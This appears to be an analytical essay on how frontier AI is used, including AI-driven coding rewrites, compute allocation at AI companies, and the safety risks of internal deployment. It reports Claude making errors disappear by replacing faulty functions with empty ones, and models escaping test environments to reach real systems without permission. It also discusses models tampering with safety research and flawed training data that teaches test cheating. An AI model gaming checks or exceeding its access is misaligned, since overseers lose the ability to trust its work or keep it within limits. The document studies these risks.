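The clearest public figures for individual projects come from software. Bun, a free tool that runs and packages JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator Jarred Sumner describes using AI to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust automatically prevents several kinds of memory error that had crashed Bun.

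Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude. He tried them on three files, then applied them to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. At its peak, the project used about 64 copies at once.

The translated code produced about 16,000 errors when Claude first tried to turn it into a working program. Other copies of Claude fixed them, then worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. Sumner merged the new version after 11 days, once every test had passed.

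Sumner still had to supervise the process. Early on, the copies of Claude interfered with one another's files. Later, Claude removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. He then changed the instructions and told the reviewing copies to reject such shortcuts.

The work used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 690 million of output and 72 billion of input that the system had already processed. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000. At Fable 5's launch prices, the new input would cost $59,000 and the output $34,500. The repeated input would account for the rest if it were billed at $1 per million tokens, a tenth of the usual input price, so it probably made up more than 40% of the bill.

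Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At $250,000 each, they would have cost $750,000, more than four times the AI bill. He says he would never have started such a project by hand, because it would have stopped all other work on Bun.

This is a favourable example from an interested source. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used Fable 5 before its release. As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out, an Anthropic employee doesn't have to pay for tokens. An outside company with the same code would have had to wait for the model's release and then decide whether the result was worth $165,000.

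GitHub, which Microsoft owns, completed a similar project. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Stephen Toub (2026) describes how the company moved the software that runs its Copilot agent to 800,000 lines of Rust, and writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The developers divided the work into 128 sets of changes, with automated tests and human review.

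Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, or about 15 cents per line of Rust, compared with 21 cents for Bun. The $120,000 excludes wages. One engineer on $250,000 a year would cost about $70,000 over 14.5 weeks, not counting anyone who reviewed the code. GitHub sells Copilot, so it has a reason to publicise a success.

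Both projects fit the adoption rule, because many people use the software and existing tests made the results relatively easy to check. They are weaker evidence for convex returns. The companies mainly got a large amount of competent work done quickly and didn't need a slightly better translation than anyone else could produce. A cheaper model with more supervision might also have been enough.

Sumner's project used $15,000 of AI a day, more than 1,000 times the anonymous estimate for a typical developer. The prediction is about a few very expensive projects like this, which can go unnoticed in average spending per employee.

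### Everyday use and cheaper models

Ordinary users often get the best models very soon, so high-value buyers don't always have a long head start. Axios reports that the GPT-5.6 launch on 9 July included ChatGPT Work, an agent that makes documents, spreadsheets and presentations. OpenAI offered it to Mac and Windows app users on every tier. People could use the same family of models for routine office work within weeks of the restricted preview.

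Subscriptions help explain this. A person who pays a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for each request until they reach a usage limit, so they have little reason to save the best model for important work. If heavy users cost more to serve than they pay, lighter users or investors cover the difference. Companies may accept this to attract customers or collect data. Under a flat fee, use doesn't show willingness to pay, so usage counts from subscriptions are weak evidence of which tasks could justify the full cost.

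Some companies are moving away from this arrangement. GitHub switched 4.7 million Copilot users to credits deducted according to how many tokens they use, and many developers complained. A developer who runs the best model on a trivial change now has fewer credits left for difficult work. If use of the strongest models shifts towards harder tasks after a change like this, that would be good evidence for the prediction.

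Businesses have also begun to question how much they spend on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes "sticker shock" among corporate customers and growing interest in cheaper models. One client spent about half a billion dollars in a month. The article also cites the consulting firm Bain, which surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that after companies had invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". Altman called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

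This is evidence against the idea that companies buy expensive AI only where it pays. Many seem to have bought it first and looked for the value later, so their spending in early 2026 may reflect experiments, fashion or fear of falling behind as much as a careful ranking of uses.

Software can now do some of that ranking. A router sends each request to the cheapest model that seems likely to handle it. Factory, which makes coding agents, offers one that it says cuts inference costs by up to 25%. If the cheaper model costs a fifth as much, saving 25% requires moving requests that made up about 31% of the original bill.

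Routing sends easy tasks to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model. This reduces total spending on frontier models but still fits the prediction for individual tasks. It would count against the prediction if routers also sent most high-stakes work to cheap models and the results were just as good. Difficulty isn't the same as value, so a router that sorts tasks only by difficulty might use the best model on a hard puzzle and a weak one on an easy but extremely important contract.

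Customers also disagree about which model is best. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media company Every, told followers on X to use Fable for the most ambitious work and GPT-5.6 for getting "around town". Other early testers found GPT-5.6 more reliable for regular tasks. A buyer who picks the cheaper model may think it is better for the job.

### Valuable work that has to wait

Safety rules can give the most valuable fields worse access than ordinary ones. When a user asks Fable 5.1 for help with high-risk cybersecurity or life science work, it refuses or passes the request to one of Anthropic's Opus models. A biologist without special permission may therefore get a different model for a drug project, while an office worker can use Fable for a sales presentation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers the less restricted version to cyberdefenders and life scientists who apply and pass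 vetting.

Customers outside these programmes may also lose time. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, engineers doing legitimate work on software flaws or chemistry results could face refusals, pauses and account reviews when using GPT-5.6. These disruptions most affect fields where an expensive AI might otherwise be worth the money.

Legal liability has a similar effect because it raises the cost of checking the AI's work. Suppose an AI saves a law firm $5,000 by drafting a court document, but the lawyer who signs it must spend $4,000 worth of time checking every claim. The firm gains only $1,000 before paying for the AI. Even when the case is worth millions, a better model adds little if the lawyer must still do the same checks.

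Physical trials delay the reward from using expensive AI. If a company needs two years to find a promising drug and eight years to test it, an AI that cuts the search to six months brings the drug to patients 15% sooner. The company will learn only years later whether the expensive model found a better drug than a cheap model would have, so its spending in 2026 will depend on how well it believes the model picks drugs.

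## How AI companies use their own strongest models

The best test of whether AI companies put AI research ahead of other uses of their models is whether they give it chips that customers would pay well to use. Using a new model for research before its release is weaker evidence, because the companies always have their own models first.

### Dividing the compute

Serving customers took roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Dwarkesh Patel cites in his essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He guessed that the share had since risen to about half or more, but later figures are lower than that.

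| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Not given | About 25% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | About 40% | Epoch AI's calculation from press reports |
| Leading AI companies, August 2026 | 60% | 40% | Dylan Patel's estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most | Under a third | Coverage of the company's filing |

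Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. The research figure is Anthropic's reported training costs. The second figure assumes that all the costs implied by a reported 40% profit margin on $4.5 billion of revenue were for serving customers.

The August estimate comes from Dwarkesh's interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. Dylan Patel divides the 60% into 50% for research (tests of new designs, data and settings) and 10% for development (training the models that the company will sell). He believes Anthropic trained Mythos on less than 200 megawatts for about two months, though it had access to far more. Patel's firm sells analysis of this industry, and he didn't explain how he reached the 50/10/40 split.

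The last row is the most reliable because it comes from a document Anthropic prepared for investors. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and that less than a third of it served customers. Revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), or at least about $5.50 for each dollar of compute that served customers. At that rate, Anthropic could presumably have sold more by using less of its compute for research.

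However, a large research budget doesn't show that AI does the research, because most of the compute could be running experiments that people designed. The most direct evidence on the prediction comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), which reports that AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute during one week in July. If research and development took two thirds of all the company's chips, AI-driven research used about 8% of them, far less than customers did.

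This doesn't contradict the prediction, which is about where expensive AI is worth most per chip-hour, not where people use it most. But it makes the 60% figure poor evidence for the prediction.

### What a megawatt of research costs

Dylan Patel expects AI companies to give customers a shrinking share of their compute, even as each megawatt they sell earns more. He admits most people expect the opposite. He argues that executives and boards would rather use the extra profits to build more capable AI than pay them to shareholders, because they expect that AI to be far more profitable.

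His figures show how much this would cost. Suppose a company has 5,000 megawatts. He expects both OpenAI and Anthropic to exceed about that much by the end of 2026. The company uses 40% of its megawatts to serve customers and earns $50 million a year per megawatt, which he says Anthropic has reached. It then moves 500 megawatts from serving customers to research.

- Revenue falls by $25 billion a year.
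- Compute for research and training rises from 3,000 megawatts to 3,500, or by a sixth.
- Progress in software becomes about 7% faster, if it is proportional to research compute to the power of 0.45. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this exponent, which he takes from a model by Ryan Greenblatt.

A 7% gain is equivalent to 26 extra days of progress a year, so each day costs almost $1 billion.

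Ordinary sales would be slow to repay that. If a year of normal progress raised revenue per megawatt from $50 million to $75 million, 7% more progress would add another $1.8 million per megawatt, or less than $3 billion a year across the 1,500 megawatts still serving customers. The move depends on convex returns. It makes sense if the gains last for many years, or if a lead of a few weeks could decide which company wins a very large market.

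The cost is probably lower than $25 billion, because the last customers added usually bring in less revenue than the average customer. If a company had to cut prices to expand its customer service from 2,000 to 2,200 megawatts, revenue might fall from $50 million to $47 million per megawatt. Total revenue would then rise from $100 billion to $103.4 billion, or only $17 million for each extra megawatt. At that rate, moving 500 megawatts to research would cost $8.5 billion.

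A company that can rent more compute doesn't have to take any from customers. Another 500 megawatts would cost $5 billion to $7.5 billion a year at the usual price of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, or $12.5 billion to $20 billion at the $25 million to $40 million that SpaceX charged for capacity it had ready.

Better AI researchers would also make research compute more valuable. In the model that Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the amount of research labour, an extra chip adds 46% more to progress (2^0.55), and this advantage lasts until the company also doubles its research compute. So a company whose staff get a lot of help from AI has good reason to buy them more chips. Tadepalli concludes that accounting for this effect cuts AI's own share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

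Patel thinks the shift has begun. He points out that Anthropic kept adding compute through the summer of 2026 while its revenue growth slowed, and infers that more of the new chips went to research. Lower prices or weaker demand would produce the same pattern. Sacra reports that the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute spending fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, and that the company mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term compute for its lower margin. So part of the change came from paying more for chips, regardless of how the company used them.

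Patel also concedes that the companies don't formally compare future earnings from research with current sales. Their choices may reflect ambition as much as any ranking of uses.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published several measures of AI's part in the company's own work. All but the last row of this table come from Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Method |
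|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Share of the code merged into the company's codebase |
| Gain in research staff's output | About 4 times | Median guess of 130 employees in March 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026 | Another Claude model judged each session |
| Speedup of a small training program | About 52 times in April 2026 | Timed the program before and after Claude's changes |
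| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% | Classified work by how far AI directs it |

The speed test has the clearest method. Claude gets a program that trains a small model and must make it run faster while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. Like the TasteVal tasks, this test has a fixed goal and a result that takes little time and few resources to check.

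The survey is weaker evidence because employees had to imagine how much they would have produced without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

A fourfold gain in personal output also doesn't make research four times as fast, because experiments still take time and chips. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

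None of this shows whether Claude has good research judgement. Anthropic tried to measure that using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed each model only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

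Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure is uncertain by about 8 or 9 percentage points.

The way Anthropic chose the moments favours the models. It is like testing a chess program only on positions where a grandmaster blundered, since even a mediocre move may beat a blunder. Anthropic acknowledges that the test doesn't compare people and models fairly, and uses it to track progress between models. The judge was also a Claude model, which may prefer suggestions that resemble its own. The result is evidence that Claude's judgement has improved, but not that it is better than a researcher's.

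Anthropic has also let Claude run a whole project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and a company may get very little value from a result that fails at full size, even if it was cheap to produce.

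The 26% figure comes from a set of measures that Anthropic published in September (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that AI "collaborates" when it works alongside people and "leads" when it makes more of the important decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

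If the 26% of work that Claude leads is the same work that used 12% of research compute, then work led by people used about 2.6 times as much compute for the same amount of work. That would mean people still direct the experiments that use the most compute, where better judgement should be most valuable. This comparison is rough because the two figures may cover different periods or define the work differently.

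Much of what Claude does at Anthropic is ordinary engineering. In April 2026, it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Employees also use it to build exploratory tools and clean up old code, work they would otherwise not have done. Such jobs are among the last where costly frontier AI is predicted to be used. But Anthropic's staff don't pay for tokens, so they have little reason to save the best model for important decisions. We would expect them to use a very capable free assistant heavily whether or not returns are convex.

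### Faster experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's high-speed service, Ultrafast, is a better test because its capacity is limited. OpenAI says a group of its own developers tried it on GPT-5.6 Sol before the August preview to find out which jobs benefited.

OpenAI's staff used Ultrafast mainly to deal with system failures and to do research. When a system failed, it read logs and staff conversations, suggested what to check next and helped prepare a repair, while engineers made the final decisions. Researchers used it to search internal sources, query data and summarise results. Before Ultrafast, they often started a batch of experiments in the evening and reviewed it the next morning. OpenAI says they are now beginning to fit several rounds into a working day.

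A faster model can't speed up the experiments themselves. If an experiment runs for eight hours and the AI spends two hours analyzing it and preparing the next one, making the AI 14 times as fast shortens the cycle from ten hours to a little over eight. If the experiment takes only 30 minutes, the cycle falls from two and a half hours to 39 minutes, nearly four times as fast. Ultrafast should therefore help most with small experiments, where an ordinary model causes most of the delay.

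Dylan Patel takes OpenAI's internal use as a sign that the fastest AI is worth far more to the company than to customers. OpenAI's account only partly supports this. The company offered the same scarce service to online shops and support teams during the preview, and it gave no figures for how it divided the capacity or how much faster its research became. Using Ultrafast to repair failures fits the adoption rule, since a short delay in a repair can affect every customer at once.

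### Famous problems

AI companies have also used very capable models on famous problems in mathematics and computer science. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. It stated that the time to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many results in computer science depended on it.

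Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its result. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI had also published AI-generated methods for multiplying whole numbers and computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that take very slightly fewer steps than the previous best.

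This work fits half of the theory. An almost correct proof is worth little, and software can verify OpenAI's proof of its 3-SAT result, so the company didn't need an expert better than its model.

The reward for mathematics fits less well, because anyone can read and reuse a published proof, so the company that paid for it gets only a small part of its value. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The predicted order put mathematics sixth for this reason, yet AI companies used some of their strongest models on it before any paying customer had them.

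AI companies have other reasons to use their strongest models on famous problems. A famous problem is a hard test with a clear answer, so it helps a company find out what a new model can do. Solving one also brings excellent publicity, most of which goes to the first solution. That publicity has the wide reach that the theory requires, even if the proof itself earns nothing. Two companies reaching the same result within weeks suggests that they were at least partly competing for it. But if reputation is the main reward, these projects are better evidence of how AI companies advertise than of which research is worth the most compute.

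### Why research doesn't get everything

AI companies depend on customers to fund their research. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. AI companies used to cover such costs with investors' money, but more of the funding now comes from sales.

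A company that wants as much research compute as possible over several years may therefore do best to serve customers first. If it earns $50 million a year from a megawatt, it can pay for nearly four more at $13 million each, but only a little more than one at $40 million. Selling AI is thus a much better way to expand research when chips are cheap than when they are scarce. Patel similarly says that the only reason to serve so many customers is to afford more training. On this view, research can be the most valuable use of compute even when customers get a large share of it.

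Companies also limit their own use of new models. Patel said in August that OpenAI hadn't widely deployed Astra even internally and had stopped training models for two weeks. The restriction was temporary, since OpenAI gave Astra to its staff some weeks before the public launch in September. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August risk report refers to two internal models. If a company restricts its best model over safety fears, its researchers may have to use the second best, however valuable their work, and internal demand can't explain who gets first use during that period.

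Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders have usually overestimated this figure, which is a reason for caution about estimates like Patel's.

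If algorithms matter most, it makes sense to spend more on research than on the final training run, as Patel says the companies do. A company can also use a better algorithm in every later model. But people found many of these algorithms before AI could do much research, so Kaplan's statement doesn't show that the strongest AI found them.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is a reason not to run an expensive model for every research task, since its chips could be running experiments instead. It is also the best reason to use such a model where it reduces the chip time that experiments need, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on the small tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn set.

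## Safety risks when the strongest AI is used first inside AI companies

When an AI company uses its strongest model for its own research, people outside may not find out until much later what the model can do or where it has gone wrong. A high running cost reduces the risks by limiting how many people and copies can cause trouble at once, but it also increases them by concentrating the model's use on work that affects every later model. Most arguments on both sides are still predictions. The evidence is mainly company disclosures, one government test and what staff have told journalists.

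### Fewer copies and fewer users

After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that these chips could run "millions" of copies. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that there will be fewer copies if the model needs a lot of compute for each task. If it needs 100 times as much, the developer can use it for only 1% as many tasks on the first day.

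A forum post from early 2025, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, applies this to the fear that whoever builds the first human-level AI could run hundreds of millions of copies, which might then outmanoeuvre humanity. OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its most expensive setting. At that price, giving one task to each of 100 million copies would cost about $300 billion.

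Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an AI able to do human-level work for 10 cents an hour would have massive effects immediately, while one that cost $10,000 an hour might change very little at first. The expensive AI would spread to new groups of users as its price fell, and safety researchers could study it in the meantime. If prices fall tenfold a year, an AI that costs $10,000 an hour today will cost $10 an hour in three years. Spending $1 million now would buy 100 hours with a system that most companies couldn't yet afford. Ord warns that prices will eventually stop falling, and nobody knows at what level.

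High running costs may delay the strongest AI's effect on most jobs for years while barely delaying its effect on AI research. If a company's chips can run only 10,000 copies of a model instead of a million, it has far too few to replace the world's office workers. But 10,000 copies is ten times a research staff of 1,000, and the company would have a strong incentive to use them where they are worth the most.

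A small group of users should also be easier to watch. A company knows who its employees are, can record what they ask a model to do, and can quickly cut off their access. It also doesn't face strangers trying thousands of ways around its safeguards.

Companies don't always use these advantages. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't run on its contractors' chats. The 133 million chats average about 400,000 a day, so even a group much smaller than the public can produce far more text than anyone could read. The lapse doesn't show that any contractor misused a model.

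### Does the cost deter thieves and attackers?

Ord expects high running costs to make stolen models less valuable. A thief who copies a model's parameters, or weights, avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run it. If training cost $1 billion, theft saves half the total when serving customers also costs $1 billion, but less than 5% when serving them costs $20 billion.

That applies to a thief who wants to use the model on a large scale. Ord makes an exception for someone who needs only a few excellent answers, such as a group looking for information about biological or chemical weapons. The forum post adds that relying on longer reasoning instead of a larger model may make theft easier. One proposed defence is to limit how much data can leave a data centre, but a smaller model could get out even under a stricter limit.

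The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested how much one kind of misuse would cost. With its safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated, well-defended company network at a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that such models can compromise a more secure network without human help.

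At $168 per attempt, running costs would deter hardly anyone. A criminal who expected to make $10,000 from one attempt in 50 would average $200 per attempt, which covers the cost. Even if an attack on a real network cost 100 times as much, many criminal groups could afford the $16,800.

High running costs still limit misuse that takes an enormous amount of AI labour. Attacking 10 million networks at $168 each would cost about $1.7 billion. But a single attack would cost only $168, so protection against it has to come from safeguards and restricted access, and a thief who has the weights can try to remove the safeguards. High running costs therefore reduce the concern about a competitor stealing a model much more than the concern about an attacker stealing one.

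### What outsiders learn, and when

Companies and outside testers have focused on testing models before public release, and many legal duties start only when a company puts a model on the market. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests make sense because the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can do damage inside the company before release.

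According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff made heavy use of a model known publicly only as "Model 2" for coding, agents and data generation, and the company had no plans to release it. The model was one of Anthropic's strongest in the summer of 2026. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer picked up improvements.

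Outsiders couldn't run better tests of their own, so they had to interpret Anthropic's. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on one general index, which Mowshowitz equated to about a month of progress. He guessed that this lead understated the model's value for research, because Anthropic had probably not given it many general skills.

Outside reviews can also be out of date when they appear. In spring 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which already existed. Anthropic's August report covered only the period up to 15 July. Even a one-month gap matters if models are improving quickly. If the best compute multiplier in TasteVal keeps doubling every three months, it will rise by about 26% each month.

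Ord describes how the gap between internal and public models could grow much larger. A company lets a model reason at great length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeats the process with the new model.

Google DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself with the help of a slow search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained it to predict the moves the search had chosen. Within three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it could play at a professional level without search.

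It isn't clear this would work as well for language models, since it is often much harder to tell whether an answer is right than who won a game. Ord noted in October 2025 that he had not seen any company succeed with it. If one did, the high running cost would disappear before the public saw the model. A reader of the forum post asked why a company would use scarce chips to serve an expensive model to customers when it could use them to train a better and cheaper one. Ord hopes for a gradual arrival, but in that case it would be sudden.

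Heavy internal use could also be hard to detect. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a single user with a million times the usual inference needs only as much compute as a million ordinary users. That is about a thousandth of what ChatGPT's almost one billion users would need. Heavy internal use would also get around rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. By Ord's rough estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference.

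Ord's biggest worry about unequal access is that a company, or its home government, might use an extremely expensive AI for its own important work outside the open market. Convex returns make this more serious because, in a contest where a slightly better plan wins everything, such as a struggle for political power, even a small advantage in quality could decide the outcome if nobody else had the same AI.

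### How errors could reach the next model

According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 to write software and generate training data. One can infer that its mistakes will reach later models. If the model writes a faulty test, the company may keep a training method it should have rejected. If the model generates examples with a hidden flaw, the next model may learn the flaw and repeat it in the examples it generates.

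A small share of bad examples can be hard to find. If 0.1% of 100 million examples teach a model to pass tests by cheating, there are 100,000 bad examples. Someone who checks 10,000 examples at random will see about ten bad ones and might not recognise the cheating.

Whether the problem grows depends on the checks. If the share of bad examples that a model generates grows by 50% with each new model, it will rise from 0.1% to about 0.76% after five models. If better checks halve the share each time, it will fall to 0.003%. Outsiders can't measure which scenario is closer to what happens at any company.

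A model might also introduce errors deliberately. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic considered whether a model with extensive access might tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by changing the results of safety research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents are evidence that agents sometimes exceed their developers' limits, but not that any model has tampered with safety research.

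### Reviews that cost little but take time

The few experts who understand the research are the most likely to catch such errors. A company might have four people who can judge whether a new training method is safe, each with 15 hours a week for reviews. If a review takes ten hours, they can finish six a week. An AI that produces 60 proposals a week would leave 54 unreviewed.

The company could review only some of the proposals. But if three of the 60 have a serious flaw and the experts choose six at random, there is a 72% chance that they review none of the flawed ones. The experts could instead spend one hour on each proposal rather than ten, but they would miss flaws that take longer to find. AI reviewers can help, but they may miss the same flaws as the model that did the work, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested mostly answered such criticism with caveats.

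Even when there are enough experts, waiting for their review can be expensive. Suppose an AI proposes a change to training that would make the next model earn an extra $10 billion a year, and three experts need two weeks to review it. At $500 an hour, their 240 hours cost $120,000. The two-week delay costs $384 million in revenue, about 3,200 times as much. The company never recovers that money if its advantage ends on a fixed date, such as the day a competitor releases an equally good model.

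If the review has a 2% chance of catching a serious flaw, it pays for itself only if the flaw would cost the company more than $19 billion. A company might reasonably decide that no flaw would cost it that much, even if the damage to everyone else could be far greater.

In the adoption rule, this delay is part of the checking cost, and it grows with the value of the work. A two-week review of a routine program delays very little, but the same review of a new training method may delay every product based on it. Companies are therefore most tempted to skip reviews of the results that will affect the most later models. This follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence that any company has skipped such a review.

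A company can shorten the delay by reviewing a method while testing it on small models. If those tests take ten days, a two-week review adds only four days and costs about $110 million instead of $384 million. This works less well if the experts need to see the finished model to judge whether it is safe.

### Why safety research may fall behind

AI makes the fastest progress on problems with a clear score, and much safety research doesn't have one. Claude agents did far better than human researchers in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, but Anthropic notes that a computer could grade the results, which isn't true of most current alignment research.

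The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 80%, closing 97% of the gap means getting 79.4% right. Nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings in a forum. According to The Decoder, they could send each idea to a server for a score. Anthropic reports that the models they were trying to improve were small, with about 4 billion parameters at most, so each test took little compute.

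Developers cannot automatically score whether a model would betray them in a situation that has never happened. Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). For a model that does a million tasks a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day. This limit holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

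Safety research differs from other AI research only in degree. Researchers have good ways to score some safety work, such as making a model resist hostile prompts, which was one of the TasteVal tasks, and they have no score for some of the most important decisions in other AI research, such as which projects to pursue. AI that is good only at scored work can also help safety researchers by writing their code and running their experiments. But in the TASTE test, most models were close to chance at choosing between safety proposals, so researchers can't yet rely on them to set the direction of safety research.

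Companies also have a financial reason to favour other research over safety research. If a company ranks projects by how much it will gain from each chip-hour, safety projects may rank low because much of their benefit goes to people outside the company. When chips become scarcer, the lowest-ranked projects lose their chips first. A company that wants safety research to keep pace may therefore have to set compute aside for it in advance.

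According to EconoTimes, Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in July 2026. The formula Tadepalli uses, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, gives an idea of what a larger share might achieve. Suppose AI is less useful in safety research, adding only 20% to effective labour there while doubling it in other research. If compute were divided as before, other research would become 46% faster and safety research only 11% faster.

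| | 6% of compute for safety | 11.2% of compute for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of safety research | 1.11 times | 1.46 times |
| Pace of other research | 1.46 times | 1.43 times |

Nearly doubling the compute for safety research would let it catch up while slowing other research by only about 2.5%, because safety starts with such a small share of the compute.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that safety research benefits from extra compute as much as other research does. If the main shortage is of people who can recognise a good safety project, rather than of chips, most of the additional chips will be wasted. Keeping pace may also not be enough if safety research was already behind.

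A company could use some of the reserved compute to develop better ways to score safety methods, such as by training models with known hidden flaws and measuring how many each method finds. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but researchers would get quick feedback. The company could also give its safety staff each new model before its other researchers, and pay for the longest reasoning when they use it to check other AI work. Such checks are one of the few uses where a slightly better model might prevent an enormous loss.

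### Keeping the best models inside

Companies have already made different choices about how far to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks. The same week, Anthropic judged that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An AI analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if Anthropic carried on while others slowed down, it would probably be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). That prospect is one reason a company might hesitate to slow down alone.

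According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), many employees at both companies no longer believed by November that their strongest internal models could ever be safe to release. The article's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, told Axios that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

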